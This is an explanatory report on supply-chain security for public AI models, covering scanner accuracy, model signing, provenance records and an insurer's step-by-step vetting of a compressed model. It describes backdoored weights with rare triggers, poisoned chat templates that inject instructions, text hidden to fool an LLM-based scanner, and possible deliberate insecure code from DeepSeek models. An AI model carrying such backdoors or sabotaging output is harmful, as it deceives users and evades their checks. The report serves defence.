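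The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers put just 20 payloads of each kind into 1,000 different models. The attacks also require the victim to install an attacker's package, which may already have run the attacker's code whether or not the victim loads the model. People sometimes install extra packages for a model, but in the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories, the researchers found only 31 files listing packages to install.

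### Missed attacks and false alarms

The table compares results from three studies. The first figure in each pair is the share of malicious models that the tool missed, and the second is the share of harmless models that it flagged or refused to load.

| Tool | Method | Kellas and colleagues: 84 malicious, 252 harmless | *ShadowPickle*: 3,000 malicious, 3,000 harmless | Qin and colleagues: 92 malicious, 959 harmless |
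|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 10.7% / 6.3% | 100% / 0% | 8.4% / 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | Not tested | 100% / 0% | 0% / 28.7% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | Not tested | 0% / 94.5% | 1.2% / 99.5% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist, applied during loading | 0% / 37.7% | 32.0% / 1.8% | Not tested |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file | 47.6% / 0% | 10.6% / 0% | Not tested |
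| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library, applied during loading | 0% / 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Works out what the file would do | Not tested | Not tested | 0% / 0.7% |

The results depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. PickleScan missed every attack in one study and none in another because the studies used different attacks. Most of Qin and colleagues' malicious models came from a collection that Kellas and colleagues had put together, largely from known attacks on Hugging Face, whereas the *ShadowPickle* attacks were new.

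The false-alarm rates vary for similar reasons. Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that add their own object types to models, and PyTorch's restricted loader often rejects those types. The harmless models in *ShadowPickle* were popular text generators, which the loader rejects less often. *ShadowPickle* also excluded models that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged. PickleScan and ModelScan are free versions of two of those scanners, so it isn't surprising that they raised no false alarms.

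The figures from Qin and colleagues exclude files that a scanner couldn't read. This makes ModelScan look better than it was, because it couldn't read 218 of the 1,051 files. Rejecting every unreadable file would block many harmless models, but accepting them all would let some attacks through.

DITTO has the best results in the table, but its developers also assembled the test. Its accuracy depends on the language model that makes the final judgement, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the main results. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker might also hide text in a file to make the language model classify the file as safe. This failed in a small test, but the developers accept that a more sophisticated attempt could work. DITTO takes about four seconds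 per file, compared with a fifth of a second for PickleScan.

### A separate allowlist for each library

PickleBall, from Kellas and colleagues, is designed to avoid the false alarms caused by using one allowlist for every model. It reads the source code of the library that will load the model, such as Flair. Starting from the library's definition of a model, it finds the types of object that a model can contain, then the types that those objects can contain, and so on. It then produces a list of functions and classes that the model file may import, and a shorter list of those it may call.

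PickleBall then enforces the lists while the model loads. If the file refers to something that isn't allowed, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops the program only if it tries to use the dummy. This helps load models that contain unneeded information left over from training. For example, 17 of 18 Flair models worked with PickleBall, while PyTorch's restricted loader rejected all 18.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models but also broke 51 of the 252 harmless ones. YOLO models made up 44 of those 51, and many of them referred to the same code by inconsistent names. PickleBall handled 96% of the harmless models that weren't YOLO models. It took a median of 14 seconds to create the lists for a library and added under 2% to the typical loading time.

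Someone has to create new lists when a library changes, and Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. An attacker might also find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, although the researchers knew of no such attack. *ShadowPickle* did not test PickleBall because it needs preparation for each library, so nobody knows how well it would detect that paper's attacks.

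### Which gaps have been closed?

Developers have fixed some of these problems, but the free scanners still had many of them when researchers tested them in 2026.

| Gap | What improved | What remained in the 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pickles in unusual packages | Protect AI updated its online scanner to cover some of them | PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling could not read any of seven examples |
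| Files that make a scanner stop | Hugging Face improved its handling of broken pickles after the nullifAI case | PickleScan caught the one example tested, but ModelScan did not |
| Harmful functions missing from the lists | Protect AI updated its online scanner | PickleScan caught 7 of 57 examples and ModelScan caught none |
| Several pickles in one file, with the attack in a later one | PickleScan caught all five examples | ModelScan caught none |
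| Harmful code outside the pickle | The *ShadowPickle* researchers wrote patches for PyTorch's loader and Fickling | PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the 3,000 models |
| Functions that the pickle names indirectly | PickleScan flagged both examples as using an unknown function | ModelScan missed both, and Fickling could not read them |

Some gaps are hard to close because legitimate software uses the same features. Keras removed one of the loading routes Liu and colleagues found. NVIDIA removed another from NeMo, its library for speech and language models, but delayed fixing a second one by a year because any fix would have made the program unusable. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models, replied that a similar route was an intentional feature.

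### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms if malicious models are rare. Düzgün found five malicious repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags only 1% of the clean ones:

- Clean repositories: 226,310 − 5 = 226,305
- False alarms: 1% of 226,305 = about 2,263
- All alarms: 2,263 + 5 = 2,268
- Share of alarms that are real: 5 ÷ 2,268 = about 0.2%

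Checking the false alarms by hand at ten minutes each would take about 377 hours, or more than nine working weeks. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 45,000 clean repositories.

The same problem affects pickle scanners. In Qin and colleagues' test, about 93% of DITTO's alarms were real, but nearly 9% of the models were malicious. Casey and colleagues found only nine clearly dangerous models among 12,973 on Hugging Face. In a collection like that, DITTO's 0.7% false-alarm rate would produce about 91 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

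Scanning is much easier for a company that uses a few models than for Hugging Face. If the company downloads 200 models a year, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about two. Someone can investigate both properly, so a strict scanner may suit a company even if it would be impractical for the whole hub. Fickling would still be too strict, because it would flag nearly all 200.

### Why file scanners cannot judge the weights

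These tools look for instructions, suspicious text or data in the wrong place, and a backdoor in the weights needs none of these. A clean safetensors file and one with a backdoor can hold arrays with the same names and shapes and differ only in the numbers. Fine-tuning also changes the numbers, so a difference from the original model is weak evidence of a backdoor.

Some scanners also look for suspicious operations in a model's architecture. They can do this because the file lists those operations, but they can't check the weights the same way because weights don't list operations.

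Kellas and colleagues say that PickleBall does not protect against altered weights, and the other three studies tested only attacks that run code. A "safe" label on a safetensors file therefore means only that loading the weights should not run malicious code.

### Does cheap screening still help?

Scanner makers can reply that a scanner doesn't need to stop every skilled attacker to be useful. Many attacks are crude, and a check taking a fraction of a second can catch them before anyone loads the model. Liu and colleagues got past all four scanners they tested, but they say companies such as Hugging Face and Protect AI see scanning on the hub as the best compromise between security and convenience.

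*ShadowPickle* also tested the free scanners on 85 malicious models that an earlier study had collected from Hugging Face. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of the 85, though both had missed all 3,000 of the new attacks. Most of the 85 models used well-known functions that were already on the denylists.

But 84 out of 85 is probably too high. The earlier study used a scanner to find those models, so attacks that scanners tend to miss were less likely to be in the collection. The scanners' developers also had time to learn from published attacks. Hugging Face's scanner had missed both nullifAI models before ReversingLabs reported them.

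Several of the attacks in 2026 also avoided pickle. The fake Privacy Filter used a script, the autumn's fake Qwen2 models used custom Python code, and Mir2k and timdedid used GGUF templates. A perfect pickle scanner would not have stopped any of these. Basic pickle scanning is still useful because old pickle attacks remain easy to copy, but to catch the crude attacks now in use, Hugging Face would need to check scripts, Python files and templates as routinely as it checks pickle files.

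## What can signatures and records of origin prove?

Signatures and records of origin help show whether a file has changed, who published it and how they made it, while scanners look for signs of harm inside the file. Signatures and records can make it much harder for an attacker to swap a good model for a bad one, but they cannot show that a model behaves well.

### Checking that a file has not changed

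The simplest check is to compare a file's cryptographic hash with the expected one. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whatever the file's size, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. If the hashes match, the user almost certainly has the expected file.

As with Mir2k's files, a hash that comes from the attacker will match the attacker's file, so the user has to get the expected hash from a trusted source, such as their own record from when they reviewed the model.

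Pinning a revision works similarly. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* explains that the download command fetches the latest version on a repository's main branch unless the user names a revision (a branch, tag or commit hash). Only a commit hash is a reliable pin, because the owner can move a branch or tag to different files. Someone also has to review new versions and update the pin.

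Checking a large model can add little delay if it is hashed while it downloads. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that this added under 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas reading the whole model again afterwards added up to 53%.

### Signing a model

A digital signature can show who published a file, which a hash cannot. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the linked public key can check it.

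Keys are hard to manage, though, because developers have to keep the private one safe for years and users have to find out whose public key is whose. Hugging Face lets people sign their uploads with keys of this kind (Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*). *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of the hub's models. PyPI dropped a similar option in 2023, partly because nobody could verify many of the signatures.

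Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, replaces long-lived keys with temporary ones. In June 2025, OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, announced OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard format for signing models (OpenSSF, 2025). The format works with Sigstore, ordinary keys and company certificates.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. The steps below follow the general procedure that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, with the address from IBM's *Signature verification*:

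1. The signing program hashes every file in the model and lists the results in a manifest.
2. IBM's release team logs in to the company's identity service, which issues a token confirming that the team controls the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate linking the key to the address, typically valid for ten minutes.
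4. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Nobody needs the private key after that.
5. Rekor returns proof that it has recorded the signature. The program saves this proof with the signature and certificate in a file called model.sig, which IBM publishes with the model.

A manifest is short. For a small language model it might contain these lines, with invented hashes cut to a few characters:

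| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 41d0…e7 |
| model.safetensors | 9c2f…05 |
| tokenizer.json | 77ab…d1 |
| chat_template.jinja | b83a…6c |

To verify the model, the user runs a command that includes IBM's address and identity service. The program checks that the certificate names both, that Rekor recorded the signature and that the signature matches the manifest. It then hashes the downloaded files again. If someone has changed one word of the chat template, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest and the check fails. IBM also tells users to check that nobody has added or removed a file.

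Checking the address is essential because anyone can get a valid signature for their own address. A user who checks only that the signature is valid will accept a model signed by an impostor.

Rekor's log lets publishers look for signatures made in their name without permission, and lets users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, in which each hash combines the two below it. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, because doubling 30 times gives just over a billion. But the log only helps people detect a false signature after it has been made, and only if the publisher checks the log.

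Meiklejohn and colleagues timed model signing on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. Signing took 1.5 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B (30 gigabytes), just under three minutes for Llama-3.1-70B (263 gigabytes) and 32 minutes for Llama-3.1-405B (2.3 terabytes). Hashing took nearly all of the time for the larger models. The 8B result was unusually fast because a model of that size fits in the server's memory. At the 70B model's rate, signing the 8B model would have taken about 19 seconds, which is still fast.

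### Which files does the signature cover?

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. An example in Sigstore's documentation leaves out README.md. This is reasonable for a description the publisher will keep editing, but a publisher could also leave out the chat template.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined releases in which the publisher signs only some files, such as the weights. An attacker could change the templates and other supporting files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would have prevented the attack. The researchers write that open hubs rarely do this because people treat templates and settings as freely editable.

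Kliukovkin warns that if a server verifies a model only once, at startup, another program with access to the same storage could change the files afterwards.

### Recording how someone made a model

A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the signer made it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for recording that process. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA provenance record covers who ran the build, the instructions and parameters, the environment settings, and the hashes of everything the build depended on.

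SLSA was designed for ordinary software, but Google (2023) proposed using it for models. For a fine-tuned model, the record could name the service that ran the training, the script and its settings, and the hashes of the parent model and dataset. Ideally the training service signs the record, so the developer cannot claim to have used a different script. If a training library later turned out to have a security flaw, its users could use these records to find every model made with it.

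A record of origin identifies what went into a model but doesn't show that those components were safe. A poisoned dataset has a hash like any other dataset, and an attacker who controls the training service can make it sign a false record.

An AI bill of materials, or AI BOM, is a broader list of what went into a model or system. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. This invented entry describes a customer-support model that a company fine-tuned from one of IBM's:

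| Information | Example | CycloneDX field | SPDX 3.0 field or relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of component | Machine-learning model | type | AIPackage |
| Name and version | support-assistant 1.2 | name, version | name, packageVersion |
| Hash | SHA-256: 7d3e…91 | hashes | verifiedUsing |
| Parent model | granite-4.2-3b | pedigree.ancestors | descendantOf |
| Training data | support-tickets-2025 | modelCard.modelParameters.datasets | trainedOn |
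| Licence | Apache 2.0 | licenses | hasDeclaredLicense |

The parent's name would help the company find this model if IBM announced a fault in the original. But the entry, like the parent tags on Hugging Face, depends on the producer's honesty. A signature would show who made the claims, but not whether they are true.

Keeping such records also gets harder as more people work on a model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some models in commercial use involve dozens of contributors, and that adapters and prompt templates may be combined with a model only when it runs. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose making the records compulsory, so that a company's automated systems would not pass on a model without verifiable claims about how it was trained and released.

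### Proving what a model learned from

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that producers make a cryptographic commitment to their training data. The producer hashes each item together with a random number, which keeps the item secret, and arranges the hashes in a tree like Rekor's. It needs to publish only the top hash and a public key, perhaps in an AI BOM. If a newspaper later asks whether an article was in the data, the producer can prove whether it was among the committed items without revealing the others. In a test with 100 million items, making the commitment took 96 seconds, and proving or checking one item took tens of microseconds.

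The proof covers only what is on the list, and the producer may have trained on other data. It would also be little use for finding a backdoor, because someone would have to ask about the exact poisoned document, and changing one character of a document changes its hash.

Researchers have suggested several ways to connect the data to the finished weights:

- **A training transcript.** Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that the producer give a checker a record of the training run, designed to show that a particular dataset and settings produced the weights. The checker also needs the whole dataset, which most large laboratories keep secret. A regulator might be allowed to see it, but the public would not.
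- **A zero-knowledge proof.** This is a mathematical proof that the training was done correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the data. Researchers have built such proofs for simple statistical models and some neural networks. In mid-2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of none that worked for large models with a reasonable proof size and running time.
- **Trusted hardware.** A protected part of a chip signs a statement of which program ran on which data. This avoids the heavy mathematics, but the user has to trust the chip's maker and design.

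Even a perfect proof of training would not show that a model is safe, because it would establish which data the producer used but not whether that data was poisoned. The proof would still be valuable if experts could examine the data, since they would know it was the dataset used to train the model.

### Rebuilding a compressed copy

It is easier to prove that a compressed model came from a particular original. IBM's signature does not cover somebody else's compressed copy of Granite. The repackager could sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this proves only who made it. A dishonest repackager can sign a backdoored copy too.

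The better check is to repeat the compression and compare the results. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model files. Up to 148 had accessible original weights and any calibration file they needed (measurements that help the compression program decide which weights matter most). But none recorded enough information for an exact repeat, because none fully described the program and computer that did the compression. Nineteen gave the version of llama.cpp, and none gave the compiler settings that affect rounding.

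Those settings matter because some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.054:

- Rounding twice: 1.69 becomes 1.7, and 1.7 + 0.054 = 1.754, which becomes 1.8.
- Rounding once: 1.69 + 0.054 = 1.744, which becomes 1.7.

Real computers keep far more digits, but the tiny differences still change some of the compressed weights, so two honest people can get different files from the same original.

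Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four Qwen repositories. Using the information on the model cards, they matched only one exactly. Seven matched after they added the right compiler setting and the repackager's choices about which layers to store more precisely. For a compressed copy of IBM's granite-4.2-3b, 263 of 363 weight arrays matched at first, and all 363 matched once the researchers knew the repackager's choices.

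This is encouraging, but every file came from the same repackager, who publishes the full-precision weights and calibration files. Others may disclose less. Better records would take little extra work. In one test, turning off the combined multiply-and-add operation made the files identical on both types of computer for all four compression formats, with no measurable effect on quality. Repackagers would also need to publish the calibration file itself, because Liu and Tsai could not reproduce one exactly even from the same text.

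A match shows that the repackager compressed the original faithfully, but the original may still be unsafe. An attacker can design weights whose harmful behaviour appears only after compression, and an honest rebuild would reproduce that behaviour. Fine-tuned models are harder to check this way because the third party would need the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training.

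### Do open models need signing?

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue for signing models. They reason that attackers already exploit the model supply chain, that users cannot check publishers' claims, and that signing is mature and needs few enough resources for hubs to adopt it now. They also wrote the software they recommend, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

Signing addresses only some attacks. Meiklejohn and colleagues say it protects against someone uploading an altered version of a model or tampering with the hub. They cite a 2023 discovery of 1,681 exposed Hugging Face access tokens, which shows that account theft is a serious possibility. However, the real attacks described earlier seem to have come from accounts the attackers had opened themselves.

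| Attack | Would checking a signature help? |
|---|---|
| Fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Yes, if OpenAI signed the original and the user required OpenAI's identity |
| Mir2k's uncensored models | No, because users had no known producer to expect |
| Takeover of an abandoned account name | Yes, if the signature names a company address, but perhaps not if it names the hub account |
| Upload with a stolen token | Yes, if signing needs a separate login |
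| Backdoor planted by the producer | No, because the producer's signature is valid |
| Training data poisoned by an outsider | No, because the producer signs the model without knowing |

Google wrote in 2023 that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the altered model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to the attacker. Traceability is weaker protection than it sounds, because the makers of PoisonGPT could have signed it as EleuterAI, and a user who missed the misspelling in the account name might have missed it in the signature too.

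The claim that users cannot check where a model came from has independent support. At an industry meeting in September 2024, one participant said it was an open problem to verify that a model came from its claimed author and that nobody had tampered with it (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025)). Tools for checking this now exist, but they help only with models that somebody has signed.

Signing takes little time, since hashing takes seconds or minutes and the other steps take under a second. The maturity of the tools is more doubtful. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the tools and the field are still changing too fast, but reply that hubs can add signing without waiting for every model library to support it.

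Having hubs sign uploads would also solve the problem of publishers not bothering to sign, but it weakens the protection against stolen accounts. If a hub automatically signs every upload with the uploader's hub identity, a thief who can upload to the account also gets a valid signature. Signing with a separate company login is safer but less convenient.

On balance, signing models is worthwhile, even though it would have stopped few of the known attacks. It takes little effort, and it protects best against someone replacing a popular model, which would expose the most people. The case for publishing commitments to training data is weaker for now, because nobody can efficiently prove that a large model's commitment matches the data it was trained on.

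### Who signs models, and who checks?

Nvidia has gone furthest, signing all the models it has published in NGC, its own model catalogue, since March 2025 and marking them with a "Signed" badge (NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*). To check a signature, a user has to install a separate tool, download the model, its signature and Nvidia's certificate, and run a command. Someone who only downloads the model is relying on the badge and has not checked the signature.

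Google's Kaggle has experimented with signing models automatically when people upload them. Kaggle would verify each signature and show the result, and users could verify it themselves. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, but calls the work a prototype. IBM still describes its signatures as experimental and warns that the feature may change.

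Hugging Face, the largest hub, has an older system for signing uploads. Signing there is voluntary and rare, though the low figure for the system's use is at least two years old. Nvidia signs its whole catalogue, and it will own Hugging Face if its purchase goes through.

Signature checking lags behind signing. Google hoped in 2023 that machine-learning libraries would build signing and verification into their ordinary save and load commands. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that checking signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Red Hat, which sells business software, distributes a tool that can verify models on servers, but administrators have to choose which programs it covers. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, so that a model with the wrong hash or signature would not start. KServe's developers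 were still reviewing the proposal. Most signatures therefore protect only people who take extra steps to check them. Nguyen and colleagues found no common pattern of such checks in public code that uses flagged models.

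## What should an organisation check before it uses a public model?

No check can show that a public model is safe, so an organisation has to combine several imperfect ones. It can also limit the damage the model could do if they all miss a problem. Industry groups and governments have published a lot of advice on both, most of it voluntary.

### What current guidance recommends

The most detailed industry advice is in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). The coalition had 45 partner organisations when it released the paper that June, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025). Its main recommendations for models are to:

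- use only file formats that cannot run code when a model loads
- check a model's signature before loading it, before deployment and while it is in service
- refuse to deploy a model without a proper record of its origin
- keep verified files in a secure internal store that few people can change
- prepare a plan for dealing with a tampered model.

Few public models have signatures or full records of origin, so a company that followed all of this strictly could use very little of what is on Hugging Face. The coalition also warns against assuming that a company's own models are safe, because an employee with access to the storage could alter one and leave few traces.

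NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026) gives joint advice from the cybersecurity agencies of eight countries, including Australia, the UK and the US. The agencies recommend that organisations keep an AI bill of materials and a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. They also advise choosing reputable producers, but treating everything from the web as untrusted.

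The agencies suggest compressing or fine-tuning a model because this can disrupt malware hidden in its weights, but neither method reliably removes a backdoor or a poisoned chat template.

CISA published a guide to open-source software for US federal agencies in July 2026. An agency should first check whether it can see enough of how a model was trained, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). If it can't, CISA recommends treating the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and managing the risk more strictly. That would apply to most well-known open-weight models, because their producers rarely publish enough about the training data.

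The G7's cybersecurity group has also agreed on the minimum contents of an AI BOM, as ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) announced in May.

### Which parts are binding?

| Document | Who it is for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI's paper | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | No |
| Eight-country guidance | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | No |
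| CISA's guide | US federal civilian agencies | No, although an executive order required CISA to write it |
| G7 minimum contents for an AI BOM | Companies and public bodies | No |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU, with duties that depend on the system | Yes, as each part takes effect |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Yes, in stages |

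The entry on CISA draws on CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. The law firm Morgan Lewis compares the G7 document with the AI Act in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), and suggests that following the voluntary list could help a company meet some of its legal duties.

The Cyber Resilience Act matters most to companies that sell products with a downloaded model inside. They have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026, a deadline covered in OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). From December 2027 they must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, which OpenSSF (2026) is trying to make easier. These duties would probably not apply to a company that runs a model only for its own staff, because it is not selling a product. It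 could still break data-protection law if the model leaked customers' information.

### Checking one model from start to finish

Suppose an insurance company wants to summarise customers' complaints on its own servers. A developer asks to use a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B, a GGUF file of about 14 gigabytes that a community account made from Alibaba's original. The company could check it in nine steps.

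| Step | What the company does | An attack this stops | An attack that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publisher | Finds the account through a link on the publisher's own website | A lookalike, such as the fake Privacy Filter | An upload made with the publisher's stolen token |
| 2. Format | Accepts GGUF, but no pickle files or custom Python | Code that runs on loading, as in the nullifAI models | A poisoned chat template |
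| 3. Version | Requests one commit hash and records the file's SHA-256 hash | A later swap, or the takeover of an abandoned name | A file that was malicious from the start |
| 4. Scan | Looks for known malware and for data after the last tensor | A program at the end of the file, as in Mir2k's models | A backdoor in the weights |
| 5. Template | Compares the template with Alibaba's | A hidden instruction, as in timdedid's models | A false fact edited into the weights |
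| 6. Isolated loading | Loads the model on a machine with no network access or credentials | A reverse shell or password thief | Code that waits until the model is in service |
| 7. Tests | Runs real complaints through the model | A backdoor with a common trigger | A backdoor with a rare trigger |
| 8. Internal mirror | Makes its servers load only the approved copy | Any change on the hub after approval | An employee who alters the copy |
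| 9. Response | Withdraws the model if someone flags it | Further harm after the warning | Harm that has already happened |

The company could avoid relying on the community account by downloading Alibaba's 54-gigabyte original and compressing it. This needs a free tool and some disk space, but no training. If the company prefers the ready-made file, it should choose a publisher who shares enough detail for others to repeat the compression, and ignore download and like counts.

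To review the template, someone extracts it from the exact file the company will use and compares it with Alibaba's. Suppose there are two changes. The first alters how the template lists the tools a model can use, which may be a legitimate repair. The second adds a sentence to the prompt whenever a customer writes "refund". The company should reject the file unless the publisher has a convincing explanation for the second change. If the company's software allows, it can also load Alibaba's template instead of the file's, so that a missed difference would do no harm.

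The company should first load the model on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can delete afterwards. A container would protect it less, because one version of the fake Qwen2 malware could break out of containers. Before loading the model, the company should copy the file across, disconnect the virtual machine from the network and check that it holds no passwords, access tokens or customer data. Malware in the model then couldn't open a reverse shell to an attacker or find passwords to steal. The eight agencies recommend this kind of quarantine for outside datasets, and the same reasoning applies to models.

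The company should also record what the program does while it loads and runs the model. A summariser should need to read the model file and use memory and processors, but it has no reason to open a network connection or start another program. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording a model's normal activity so that anything unusual stands out later.

Next, the company could run 500 old complaints through the model, after removing any real customer details. If a trigger appears in one complaint in 100, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of the 500 contains it, but the chance falls to 0.5% if it appears in one in 100,000. Testers should compare the summaries with those from Alibaba's original model, because a fluent summary can be wrong in ways that a reader wouldn't notice. Compression will change some of the wording, so they should look for changed facts, unexpected links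 and commands. This comparison won't reveal a fault that the original shares.

Once the model is in service, the company should isolate it from the internet and the payments system, since it only has to receive complaints and return summaries. The company can also display the summaries as plain text, so that nobody can click a link the model has inserted. These limits are probably more useful than any of the tests because they work even when nobody has recognised the attack. A backdoor could still produce misleading summaries, so staff should read the original complaint before making an important decision.

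Now suppose that in June a researcher reports that a thief controlled the publisher's account from 3 to 5 March. If the company downloaded its copy on 20 February and the hash still matches, the thief's changes did not affect it. If it downloaded the file on 4 March, it should:

1. Use its AI BOM to find every system that contains the model, and shut the model down in each.
2. Keep a copy of the file and the logs for investigators.
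3. Replace any passwords or tokens that the model's servers could reach.
4. Recheck decisions that staff made using the summaries.

The Mir2k case showed that going back to an earlier version is safe only if someone has checked that version too. Someone also has to watch for warnings, because the company's mirror will keep supplying a model after Hugging Face has removed it. The coalition's incident-response framework, released in November 2025, gives a fuller plan. OASIS Open announced it in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

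### Who should do this work?

These checks are a lot of work for one file, and thousands of other companies may be repeating them. The coalition notes that so many organisations help build an AI system that it is hard to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Hubs could protect the most people at once. Hugging Face can see upload histories and download logs that nobody else can, and it can disable a model for everyone. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine about defence and foreign policy, says that app stores and cloud companies already screen software to varying degrees. It calls the present situation, in which nobody is responsible for harm from hosting or publishing open-weight models, "untenable", but it also says that no certification can guarantee that even a medium-sized model has no backdoor. If hubs were legally responsible for every model, they might remove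 many harmless ones, especially from small publishers who could not afford to prove their models safe.

Library developers can protect users who don't read warnings by making safe settings the default, as PyTorch's developers did with restricted loading. But safer defaults break some legitimate models, which tempts other developers, such as Flair's, to turn them off. A default therefore works best when other libraries can't override it silently.

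Only a model's publisher can know some facts about it, such as what data it was trained on. Cable and Black argue that developers who release weights without their training data are responsible for making sure the models' outputs are safe, secure and trustworthy. That is reasonable to ask of a large laboratory, but harder to ask of a volunteer who compresses models in their spare time, and an attacker will ignore it.

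Only users know what a model is connected to. The same backdoored model might write a few bad summaries for an insurance company but steal card details if it controlled a web browser. Neither Hugging Face nor Alibaba can set the right permissions for both uses. But many users have no security staff and would not know how to read a template.

Library makers and hubs should probably do more of the routine checking, since one change by either can save thousands of users from repeating it. They could block pickle code by default and compare templates automatically. Large laboratories should sign their models and publish compressed versions themselves, so that fewer users need copies made by strangers. Users would still have to decide what a model is allowed to do, because nobody else has the information needed to decide.

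### Does it matter which country a model comes from?

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the investigation began in April. The investigation looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

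Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the investigators' findings. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models, running on servers in the US, for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

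In the foreword, the chairs compare these models to equipment from China's Huawei, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt and rename them without disclosing their origin. The chairs' 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials (AI BOM), a standard for recording where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026).

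Much of the chairs' case concerns problems other than supply-chain attacks, and these problems don't show that a Chinese model would harm the company running it. One is economic dependence on China. Another is that Chinese companies copied abilities from American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a September warning by US agencies about this copying. A third is misuse. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairs cite an estimate that it cost $4,400 to remove most of the safeguards from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu.

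The evidence on hidden behaviour is more relevant. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a study suggesting that DeepSeek's models were more likely to write flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argued in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) that this might be deliberate. It could also be a side effect of training a model to avoid those subjects. The user gets insecure code either way, but only a deliberate flaw would be sabotage. The chairs' report has a classified annex, so the chairs may have stronger evidence that outsiders can't assess.

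There is a good argument for judging models by tests and isolation instead of origin. Most of the real attacks described earlier came from unknown people who used well-known Chinese and American names. A ban on Chinese models would not have stopped the fake OpenAI release. A company also may not know a model's origin, as Composer 2 shows. CISA's question about visible training applies equally to every country's models, and an isolated server can't send data to China or anywhere else.

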